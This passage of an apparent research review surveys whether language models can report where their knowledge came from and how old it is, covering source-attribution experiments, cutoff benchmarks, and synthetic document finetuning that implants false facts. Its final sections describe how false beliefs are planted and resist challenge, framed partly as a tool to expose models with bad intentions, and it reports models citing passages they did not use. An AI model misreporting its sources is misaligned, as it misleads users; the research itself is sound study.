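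They also applied d, at twice its natural size, while the model was reading the question and answering. This switched the answer itself in 51% to 85% of cases, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", even though the instructions favored the other source. Random changes switched the answer in at most 4.1% of cases, except in one condition, where they did so in 24%. The trace thus seems related to how the model chooses a source.

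It is still unclear whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained an answer. In the runs used to compute d, either both were true or neither was. In three of the four models, copying the question states alone changed 75% to 100% of reports, and copying the answer states alone changed at most 3%. The model computes the question states before it writes any of the answer, which is consistent with a record of whether the document contains an answer, but the model may also have chosen a source by then. Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by keeping a false document in place and changing only whether the instructions favored it. The resulting direction also changed some reports, but the answers differed between the two instructions, so the direction may partly encode the answer itself. A model that only registers whether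 the document contains an answer would mislead users by naming the document as its source even when it had ignored it.

Related experiments have tested whether models can tell that someone else wrote part of their answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it did not fit. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended.

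G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B using edits close to those of Afendulev and colleagues. After the model named a food of its own choosing, the researchers replaced the cached states of the user's request with those of a request to describe haggis. The model then reported that someone else had written the start of its answer. They produced this error in all eight topics they tried. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare the stored topic with the answer only when it has to report. The models in the Paris experiment may also use their trace in such a comparison, rather than reading a ready-made label.

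Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. The copying experiments clearly meet the third condition, because the text never changed. They meet the second only if the trace records which source the model used. Accuracy needs other tests, and Lindsey found introspection in general to be highly unreliable. Even the best models noticed and named a concept added to their internal activity only about 20% of the time.

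### Reports in less controlled settings

Models often misjudge which individual words influenced them. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed single words from a model's written reasoning and recorded when this changed the next word. They then asked the same model whether deleting the word would make a difference. The model wrongly answered no for 10.7% to 79.7% of the words whose removal had changed the next word, depending on the model and the test. Other models and human judges largely gave the same answers, which suggests that the models judged whether a word looked important, as any reader could, and had no special access to its effect. However, a single word such as "and" that changes the next word is a much subtler influence than a sentence that states the answer.

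Citations are a more familiar kind of source report, since citing a retrieved document implies that the statement came from it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused*, using six models of up to 14 billion parameters. They changed a date or number everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value had answered from memory, which happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. The four largest models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims, although no passage now contained the value. They cited claims taken from the passages about as often.

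The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% with shifts of two to five years and 16.3% with shifts of 120 to 200 years, and there is good reason to distrust a date that is a century off. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5 14B responded more usefully by giving both the passage's value and its stored value, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Qwen2.5 7B did this once, and the smaller models never did.

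A citation can also support an answer and still misstate where it came from, if the model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. It tests for it by taking a statement the model has already cited, adding it to an unrelated document, and checking whether the model then cites that document. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimate that about one in seven citations are unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Models trained with reinforcement learning to search and answer correctly did no better than the model they started from. The researchers in these studies did not ask the model afterwards where its answer came from, so models may have a usable trace of the source that they do not consult when they cite.

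### Reality monitoring

Psychologists have long studied reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. In a common experiment, participants see some complete word pairs and, for others, see only the first word and make up the second. Later they have to say which second words they were shown and which they made up. According to Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye's framework, people decide by the qualities of the memory, since memories of perceived things tend to have more sensory detail and memories of imagined things tend to have more traces of the mental work that produced them. People score well above chance on such pairs, but they often mistake a word they made up for one they saw.

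Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave this task to six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families, using word pairs from a human study. When asked about the source immediately after each pair, the models identified every word they had made up, but their accuracy on given words ranged from 48% to 100%. Many of the mistakes on given words began when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the given one, which made it reasonable to label that word as its own.

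In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they now identified 76.3% of the given words but only 38.5% of their own. The reversal resembles the human bias, but it is mostly a change in which answer the models preferred. They called most words external, including 61.5% of their own. Most models could barely distinguish given words from their own, though Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception.

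Ranjan and colleagues also tried telling the models after each judgment whether it was right. In the shorter version, Llama 3.3 70B became somewhat better at telling the sources apart, but its confidence predicted which of its judgments were correct worse than chance (AUROC 0.34). This was partly because its confidence differed between the words it was given and the words it generated; among the given words alone, confidence tracked accuracy better than before. Gemma 3 12B began to get the sources systematically backwards. Its judgments still contained information about the source, but taken at face value they were less accurate than chance.

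Unlike a person tested after a delay, a model can in principle look back at who wrote each word, because the earlier pairs are still part of the conversation. The failures may therefore come from not searching a long transcript well. The researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default, and if the longer conversations exceeded it, some pairs would have been missing. All six models are also well behind the current best. Still, the results show that a correct source report right after an answer, which is all that Afendulev and colleagues tested, does not reliably predict what a model will say twenty exchanges later.

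### Reading the source from hidden states

A researcher can also train a probe instead of asking the model. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They picked a name from a Wikipedia passage and checked whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, they removed the name so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. Each example therefore had only one usable source, and the passage never contradicted the model's memory.

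The probes scored up to 0.96 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, where 1.0 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording explains some, but not most, of the probes' performance. On two other sets of questions, the probes were 92% to 99% accurate. One of these sets had a passage for every question and the other had none, so a probe could have done well just by detecting whether there was a passage. Brink and colleagues therefore paired facts that a model knew with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. Accuracy fell to about 72% when the irrelevant passage contained the answer, which suggests that the probe partly responds to matching words.

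The training examples had another weakness, since the models knew all the facts they recalled from memory but none of the facts they read in a passage. A probe could have learned to detect familiar facts instead of the source of an answer. To check, the researchers gave the models passages containing facts the models already knew. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage, so it is not just detecting familiar facts. But this doesn't show how often the models really used the passage, because they could have answered from either source and nobody knows which one they used.

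Errors were more common when the probe indicated that a model had used the wrong source. They were up to about 70% more common when the model had used an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and about 30% more common when it had used its memory instead of a relevant passage. Many answers were wrong even though the model had used the right source.

### When the document and memory agree

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the case in which a document contains a fact the model has already learned. The model then produces the same text whether it reads the fact in the document or recalls it from training, so the output can't reveal the source. This must be common, because search systems often retrieve pages that were also in the training data.

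Yu and colleagues ran nine models with and without a document and measured how much the document changed the hidden states. A classifier used these changes to identify whether the document dated from before or after a cutoff for likely training data, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Yu and colleagues say their method detects whether a document was probably in the model's training data, not whether the model used its memory for a particular answer. Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because the documents counted as training data were Wikipedia text from before March 2017 and the others came from after February 2018, so the classifier may partly have detected the age of the text. Matching documents by topic lowered the scores only slightly, but the method performed at chance on a different benchmark, which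 Yu and colleagues attribute to how that benchmark divides its documents.

The detectors built by Abbas and colleagues had the same problem. The best ones compared the model's probabilities for the disputed date or number with and without the passages, and reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but they mostly detected whether the model knew the value. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value unaided for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passage on 191 of them. On those 220 claims, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.65. When a passage conflicts with the model's memory, the answer at least shows which source the model followed. When the two agree, "the document" and "my own knowledge" may both be accurate answers, since the model may have drawn on both.

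### What "from memory" leaves open

A model that always reported correctly when an answer came from memory would give the same report for the true statement that Paris is the capital of France, the outdated one that Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania, and the implanted one that cakes bake at 450°F. Its reports would therefore detect invalid facts no better than guessing. Afendulev and colleagues could not have seen this problem because they used only facts that each model recalled correctly.

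Knowing whether the answer came from the prompt or from memory would still help a user a little. An answer from memory is rarely newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, so the user knows to check whether the governor has changed since then. An answer from a document is as old as the document. But the user can't tell from the source alone whether the fact has changed.

The mechanism in the cache cannot supply the missing information either. The trace forms while the model reads the prompt and answers, and the cache holds nothing from training. Learning about Wolf changed only the weights, so the model could report where it learned the fact, or how old the source was, only if training had stored those details in the weights too.

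## Benchmarks of whether models know how old their knowledge is

A model can warn that a fact may be out of date without having stored the fact's date. If it knows that its training text ends in 2022, that the year is now 2024 and that governors change every few years, it can work out that Wolf may no longer govern Pennsylvania.

Most benchmarks test only one step in judging whether a fact is out of date: stating the knowledge cutoff, placing the present date, or recognising that a question's answer changes over time. Few test whether a model identifies a particular answer it holds as probably out of date. A model may also pass one step and fail another, for example by stating its cutoff correctly but treating that date as today's.

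### Stating the cutoff

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measured each model's knowledge cutoff and compared it with the date the model gave when asked and the date its developer had published, if there was one. The benchmark has 1,713 questions based on news reports from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, that a model should not be able to answer without having read about the event. One question asks for the date a certain actor died. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. To locate the cutoff, an algorithm then searched for dates at which the average score dropped.

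| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model states | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
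| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Of the 34 models with a measurable drop, about 20 stated a cutoff earlier than their last drop, at least ten of them by more than a year. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer cautiously about its knowledge, or that its self-assessments are inaccurate. Their data also fit the simpler explanation that some models may simply be repeating training text about an older chatbot. GPT-OSS-120B, the smaller GPT-OSS model and OpenChat 3.5, which comes from another developer, all stated September 2021, the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

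Some models' answers and refusals showed where their knowledge ended more accurately than the cutoff dates they stated. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as late 2023, about a year too early. It answered questions about 2024 well, and its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around the measured boundary. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, refused only 12.6% of the questions after its accuracy dropped and answered most of the rest wrongly.

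Thirteen models from nine companies show a drop between 12 and 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues interpret early drops as possible traces of separate training phases, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same two weeks. A change in the questions, or in the web text that all the companies draw on, seems a more likely cause.

### Claiming to know a dated fact

Analysts often backtest a forecasting method, meaning they test it on past data. A language model that remembers the outcomes will look like a better forecaster than it is. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether a model's own statements can keep remembered outcomes out of a backtest. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 companies, and the Federal Reserve's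 interest-rate decisions.

Each fact appears in three tasks. In the value task, the model must pick the right value from three or four options. In the claim task, each value is listed twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once as a guess, so a single choice shows both the model's answer and whether it claims to know it. The model has to recall the value in one version of this task and predict it in another. The dated task is the same as the prediction version, except that the model is told to assume that it is the last day of the month before and to answer as it would on that date.

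Many of these figures barely change from month to month, so a model could score well by repeating the previous one. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on only 1,340 facts: the numerical facts for which repeating last month's value gives the wrong answer, and all the interest-rate decisions, with rises, cuts and unchanged rates counting equally. Guessing would score about 27%. The claims in this table come from the recall version.

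| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct where it claimed to know | Correct where it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models they tested know more than they say. The first two columns exaggerate this, because the accuracies cover the 1,340 facts while the claims cover all 2,226, and because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Qian and colleagues also report how often each model disclaimed the 1,340 facts, which allows a comparison on the same material. If a model either knows a value or picks at random, then

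share known = (accuracy − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27)

By this estimate, GPT-5 knew about 67% of the facts and claimed to know 45%. DeepSeek-V3.2 knew 37% and claimed 36%, GPT-4o knew 32% and claimed 29%, and Llama 3.3 70B knew 22% and claimed 52%. The estimate is crude because a model can also rule out some options without knowing the value. Still, only GPT-5 clearly claimed too little by this measure, and Llama's overclaiming looks much worse.

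A model can claim to know the right number of facts and still pick the wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 did only somewhat better on the facts it claimed to know than on those it said it did not know. Part of this difference could arise because a model simply claims to know older facts and not recent ones, so Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period. The difference was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama, 18 for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek, so the claims do carry information about individual facts.

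GPT-5's disclaimers were nonetheless a poor guide to what it could answer. Within the period its knowledge covered, it said that it did not know 46% of the facts, then answered 75% of those correctly. It disclaimed Intel's closing price for January 2021, for example, but chose the correct figure, 55.51, from four options. The mismatch was largest for share prices, where it answered 59% correctly but claimed to know only 5%. GPT-5 may have learned that hardly anyone remembers share prices and disclaimed them as a category. Recognising a price among four options is also easier than producing it, and a model that can do only the first might reasonably say that it doesn't know the price.

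GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its published cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on monthly financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021, but it claimed to know figures up to early 2023. On the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, the same model's last drop came in September 2023. Its knowledge of major news evidently extends about two years past its knowledge of the financial figures, so no single cutoff date describes both.

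With the dated task, most models claimed less often to know the outcome already, but their accuracy barely changed. GPT-5's claims fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Claims fell from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o and from 63% to 0% for Llama, but rose from 37% to 46% for DeepSeek. Accuracy moved by at most one point in each case. This is a serious problem for a backtest, because the model presents remembered outcomes as forecasts. It is weaker evidence that models misjudge what they know, because the instruction is a supposition, like the one that puts Paris in Italy, and someone answering as of 31 December 2020 should say that they don't know January's price.

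The facts in FinDendro also cannot go out of date. For example, the inflation figure first published for June 2023 will never change. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model knows which facts it holds, and a model could get a perfect score without recognizing that any of its knowledge is out of date.

### Placing the present date

A model's weights cannot show the current date, so without outside information the model can only guess a date some time after its cutoff.

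*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures in two ways which year a model treats as current. The declarative year is the one the model gives when asked. To find the associative year, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", for each year in a range such as 1950 to 2050, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb like "was" with that of a present or future one like "is" or "will". The associative year is the first one for which the past tense is less likely.

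In 13 base models, which have only been pretrained, the associative year was off from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.71 years. Pretraining therefore leaves a fairly good trace of when the text ends, even in models that cannot state it. The base version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, declared widely different years depending on the phrasing of the question, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years. After finetuning on instructions, it declared 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted every year in the finetuning data by a fixed amount, such as 200, the declared year shifted by the same amount. The declared year thus depends heavily on which years appear in the finetuning data, and much less on how recent the model's knowledge is.

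Developers commonly give a model the date in its system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues finetuned OLMo 2 1B with such prompts, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. Its output gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. Direct edits to the weights could change either the declared year or the implied one, but an edit aimed at one left the other almost unchanged.

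The reason seems to be that the two years depend on different computations. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found a single direction in the hidden states, at the last token of the year, that controls the tense. Replacing the component along that direction with the one from another year changed the predicted tense accordingly. The model seems to look up a tense for each year much as it looks up a birthplace for a name. The researchers found no stable pathway for the declarative year, and the layers and positions that mattered varied with the wording of the question. Putting "2041" in the system prompt gives the model a number to repeat when asked for the year, but does not change the links between particular years and tenses that it learned in pretraining.

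The 1.7% makes the practical problem look larger than it is, because most of the target years were decades or centuries away, and a deployed model usually needs a shift of only a year or two. When told that it was 2029, the model used tenses that fitted 2029 exactly, but when told that it was 2041, it used tenses that fitted 2024. The largest Qwen 3.5 model tested used tenses that matched 53% of the target years.

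*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder test of whether models know the present date, checking whether they recognise that a question concerns the future. It asked 15 models questions such as who was president of the United States on a certain day in 2050, for which the correct answer was "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99.4% of the time and Llama 3 8B 2.0%. Llama 3 70B scored 29% and Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, 79%, so the difference probably comes from how developers train models to decline questions. A model that placed the present in 2021 would do as well as one that had the correct date, because 2050 is in the future either way. Questions about dates between a model's training cutoff and the present would be more informative.

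### A model that refused the date

BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* and Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) report that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. Its pretraining data included nothing after 2024, and it kept answering that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, its replies called them AI-generated fakes and listed the details that supposedly gave them away. He then realised that he had not turned on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model replied "My internal clock was wrong", apologised and accepted the date.

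Gemini 3 treated the end of its training data as the present and took evidence of later events as a sign of a trick. Some suspicion was reasonable, since anyone can paste a forged article into a prompt. But people use a model only after its training ends, often for a year or more, so a user who gives a date later than the cutoff is probably telling the truth.

This is one person's account of one conversation, though other users describe similar behaviour. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from April 2025, reports that the model blamed a 2025 date on a fault in the user's system clock. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the model to edit a newsletter about recent events. In its displayed reasoning, the model treated the whole newsletter as fiction set in 2025. These reports concern one company's models from 2025 and don't show how often this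 happened.

### Recognising questions whose answers change

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduced EverGreenQA, a benchmark built from questions that people had asked a chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question as evergreen, meaning its answer stays the same, or as mutable. The final set has 4,757 questions, with versions in seven languages. Twelve models were given ten solved examples and then classified the test questions as evergreen or mutable.

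The twelve models scored between 0.37 and 0.88 on a measure where 1.0 is perfect and random answers get 0.64. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B did best, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, and two Phi-3 models did worse than random. A small classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained for the task beat all twelve with 0.91. It receives only the question as input, so the task doesn't require access to what a model has stored.

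Labelling some questions correctly requires knowledge of the world. The number of works Stephen King has written can change only while he is alive, so labelling a question about it requires knowing whether he is still alive, and that knowledge could itself be out of date.

Pletenev and colleagues also checked whether models are less certain when they answer mutable questions. For eleven of the models, they computed two standard measures of uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in each answer, using 200 evergreen and 200 mutable questions. These measures had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 with the evergreen or mutable labels. A model may therefore correctly say that an answer tends to change, yet give its own answer about as confidently as any other. This agrees with Elbadry and colleagues' finding that confidence hardly helps to detect drift.

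Recognizing that a question is mutable is also not enough to tell whether the stored answer is wrong. Pletenev and colleagues tried to predict which of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to six standard question sets were correct. The classifier's score alone had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. It was more useful by other measures and when combined with uncertainty, and 16 of the 18 best results involved it. But only about a tenth of these questions were mutable, so most of the model's mistakes must have had other causes.

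The answer keys were also out of date. One set gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics, which the 2025 paper corrects to Milan. That correction is now out of date too, because Milan held its Games in February 2026. A benchmark with an outdated key marks a model correct for giving an old answer that the model should flag as outdated.

### Judging one stored answer

A model that knows governors change still has to decide whether its own answer for Pennsylvania is out of date, which would be easier if it could connect each stored fact to a period. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests this ability with software libraries, whose functions change between versions. Thirteen models from four families wrote better code when they had the documentation, but telling them which version to write for did not help. Their errors on changed functions came mainly from confusing versions, not from inventing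 functions. The models had apparently learned facts from several periods without a usable record of which period each belonged to. This problem was smaller in newer generations of models but had not gone away.

A model can also hold both the old and new versions of a fact and give the old one. *When Facts Change* (2025) introduced evolveQA, a benchmark built from dated documents and unrelated to *EvolveBench* despite the name. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), the documents were reports from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization, and accuracy dropped by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. Models often gave the outdated answer in their own words but picked the current one from a list, so they had some knowledge of the newer fact. That makes the error easier to correct than the one about Wolf, where the training text may contain no sign of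 a successor. But picking the current answer from a list doesn't show that a model would have said, without the list, that its first answer was old.

Pęzik and colleagues describe a case in which a missing warning could harm someone. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit for workers in February 2024. The model relied on American standards with higher thresholds and gave no hint that its information might be out of date. Its published cutoff is December 2023, before the new limit was set, but it could still have warned that safety limits change and that some time had probably passed since its cutoff. The example is imperfect because a European limit doesn't replace an American rule, and a careful answer would first have asked which country the factory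 was in.

None of these benchmarks directly measures how well models flag their own outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues had suitable questions, but they looked for signs of drift in the models' hidden states and did not ask the models whether their answers were outdated.

### What a search tool corrects

Pletenev and colleagues asked GPT-4o their 400 questions through its web interface, where the model decides when to search, and recorded when it did. Its searches correlated strongly with whether a question's answer changes over time (0.66 using the linguists' labels and 0.77 using the classifier's predictions). Their correlation with the uncertainty measures was at most 0.36, but those measures came from other models, and GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have predicted its searches better.

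GPT-4o therefore seems to have searched because of the kind of question, not because it was uncertain about a particular fact. That is a sensible policy, under which a model looks up the governor's name every time, whether or not the stored name is still right. But the policy fails when a question does not look time-sensitive, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may miss questions like the one about lead.

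Searching doesn't change a model's weights, and a model can read the correct answer from a web page without concluding that its memory was wrong. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its displayed reasoning said that the 2026 news reports suggested satire or an alternate reality. On other questions, the reasoning described search results as simulated or supposed that someone was testing the model. The post reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway.

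If the displayed reasoning reflects how Gemini 3 Pro reached its answer, the model treated the news much like a counterfactual premise, answering from the search results without accepting them as true. A user who reads only the answer can't distinguish this from a model that has recognised its memory as outdated. The user would see the difference by asking again with search turned off, or by asking a question that requires combining the news with older knowledge.

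Developers can help by supplying the date. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, users of Google's developer forum report that the model does not know the date unless the application includes it in the prompt. In *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, another user complained that the model said the 2025 Super Bowl had yet to happen, even though it had search available. The advice was to add the date to the system instructions. *Gemini in Chrome*, an unofficial copy of a system prompt for Google's browser assistant, gives the year as 2026 and tells the model to use the supplied date in search queries for time-sensitive questions. This should lead the model to look for this year's governor, but it does not require the model to compare the name it finds with the one it has stored. The model can therefore give the right answer without showing that it would have said Wolf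 without help.

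## Experiments that implant a false fact and then challenge it

An altered fact should be easier for a model to detect than an outdated one, because the original training text usually contained the true version. Implanting a false fact also makes the experiment cleaner, since the researchers know which fact they changed and what it was before.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, studied the method at Anthropic because false beliefs might make some models safer. A developer could replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous topic with harmless errors, or give a model with bad intentions a false belief that leads it to reveal them. Most of these uses would fail if the model recognized the falsehood, so the researchers tried hard to make models believe the implanted facts. Their results therefore apply to skilful alterations, and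 models might notice careless ones more easily.

### How synthetic document finetuning works

The experimenter starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, including background, supporting arguments and some consequences. A language model extracts key facts from this description, lists kinds of document that might mention each one, such as textbooks or news articles, then drafts and revises many documents of each kind. The experimenter trains the target model on these documents in the same way as in pretraining, without any examples of answering users' questions about cakes. If the model later gives 450°F as the baking temperature in conversation, it has carried the claim over from a different kind of text.

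For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 to generate. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began every synthetic document with a fixed tag, because models trained on synthetic documents alone tended to mention the fact in unrelated conversations. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though the least plausible facts needed more.

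When Slocum and colleagues took a flawed set of training documents and removed statements that contradicted the false world they described, or made the documents assert the claim more directly, models' belief in the claim rose substantially. Making the documents look more authentic raised it much less. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the fact to related matters. Direct questions are therefore a poor test of how deeply a model has absorbed a claim.

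### Four kinds of fact

In the main study, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and sorted them by how much of the model's existing knowledge contradicted them.

| Kind of fact | Example of the false claim | What contradicts it in the original training text |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing |
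| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Events after the training cutoff are the least useful for judging whether a model can detect an alteration. The model never learned the true version, and even the unmodified model often favoured the false one, because the researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version was that no such event had occurred. Models also refused to answer about 20% of questions about this period after finetuning and about 50% before it, and the scores count only the answers they gave.

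Slocum and colleagues tested a model before altering it to try to predict which false facts could be implanted successfully. They asked it to rate the plausibility of each claim from 1 to 10, and separately measured how much probability it gave to the false option in two-choice questions. The ratings were fairly weak predictors, while the probabilities accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The unaltered model's output probabilities therefore reflected how firmly it knew the truth much better than its stated ratings did.

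### Using a false fact in a task

The study compared SDF with two other ways of making a model assert something false. One was a system prompt, for which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote twenty persuasive candidates per fact and the researchers kept the most effective. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the true fact is still stored there and the false claim is a counterfactual premise.

The other method, AlphaEdit, edits a fact by changing a single entry in the model's lookup table of facts, so that the standard temperature for baking a cake maps to 450°F instead of 350°F. This works on short statements, so Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into single sentences with a clear subject and object.

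Three tests measured whether a model used the claim without being asked about it directly. The model had to complete a practical task, answer a question about a consequence of the claim, or make a rough numerical estimate of something the claim would affect. In the cake example, it estimated a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out differently. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers dropped responses that did not clearly fit either.

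On these tests SDF and prompting both worked well, except on egregious facts, and AlphaEdit mostly failed. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously set their orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked each model to advise a committee that was redesigning a finance degree and had to choose between psychology courses and more quantitative ones. The SDF model recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing the invented research. The prompted model gave almost the same advice, while the edited model weighed both options without mentioning the supposed effect. SDF models also kept to their false facts when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

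AlphaEdit's failure is limited evidence about edited facts in general, because the method changes links between pairs of concepts and these claims were stories with many parts. A sentence such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" gives the edit too little context, but adding context blurs the representation that the edit depends on. Making many more edits per claim did not consistently help. A simple edit, such as changing a country's capital, might hold up better.

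### Asking the model to doubt itself

A model that uses a false claim might still reject it when asked to reconsider. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told each model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This barely reduced belief in the claim among models that had learned it through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), but substantially reduced it among models that had been given the claim in a prompt.

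In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. One of the false facts was that they had approved it by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the SDF model answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information". The prompted and edited models both answered that voters had rejected it, though the edited model first wrote that it was not bound by any finetuning.

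The prompted model received the false claim and the warning as conflicting instructions, and its weights held the true result throughout. Its change of answer shows that the prompt had not displaced this knowledge, but it is not evidence that the model detected an error in its memory. The SDF model's answer is more informative because that model was accurately warned that its training contained a falsehood and still could not use the warning to find it.

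Another test asked the model to identify what was wrong with a passage that stated the false claim. SDF models usually missed the falsehood unless it was egregious. For the Kansas vote, the prompt attributed the passage to a different language model with some false beliefs. The SDF model made a muddled objection about when a six-week abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A model asked to find an error may therefore criticize the wrong detail. Models sometimes did moderately better when the prompt attributed a passage to another model than when it said they had written it.

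In the last of these tests, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false claim over four turns of conversation. SDF models held on to most of the implanted facts and often tried to win the argument with details from the documents, while prompted models often gave way. The Kansas debate is an odd test of whether a model can recognize an error, though. Claude argued mainly that such a narrow margin could not have changed the law so quickly, which is a poor argument because a narrow majority is enough to pass an amendment. It never said that voters had rejected the amendment, so the SDF model had some reason to stand firm. The prompted model conceded that its account was "problematic" but did not give the true result.

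Actual evidence had much more effect. When a simulated web search returned a full description of the true version, the model's belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. But Slocum and colleagues also gave the unmodified model a search result that supported the false version, and for most kinds of fact this shifted its belief by a similar amount. As with the medical documents that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the drop in belief therefore does not show that the model recognized its memory as unreliable.

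A more demanding challenge is to point out a fact the model accepts that conflicts with the implanted one. SDF models did not abandon their claims in response. They often reconciled the two facts vaguely, for instance by replying that the matter required a nuanced understanding.

### More time to think

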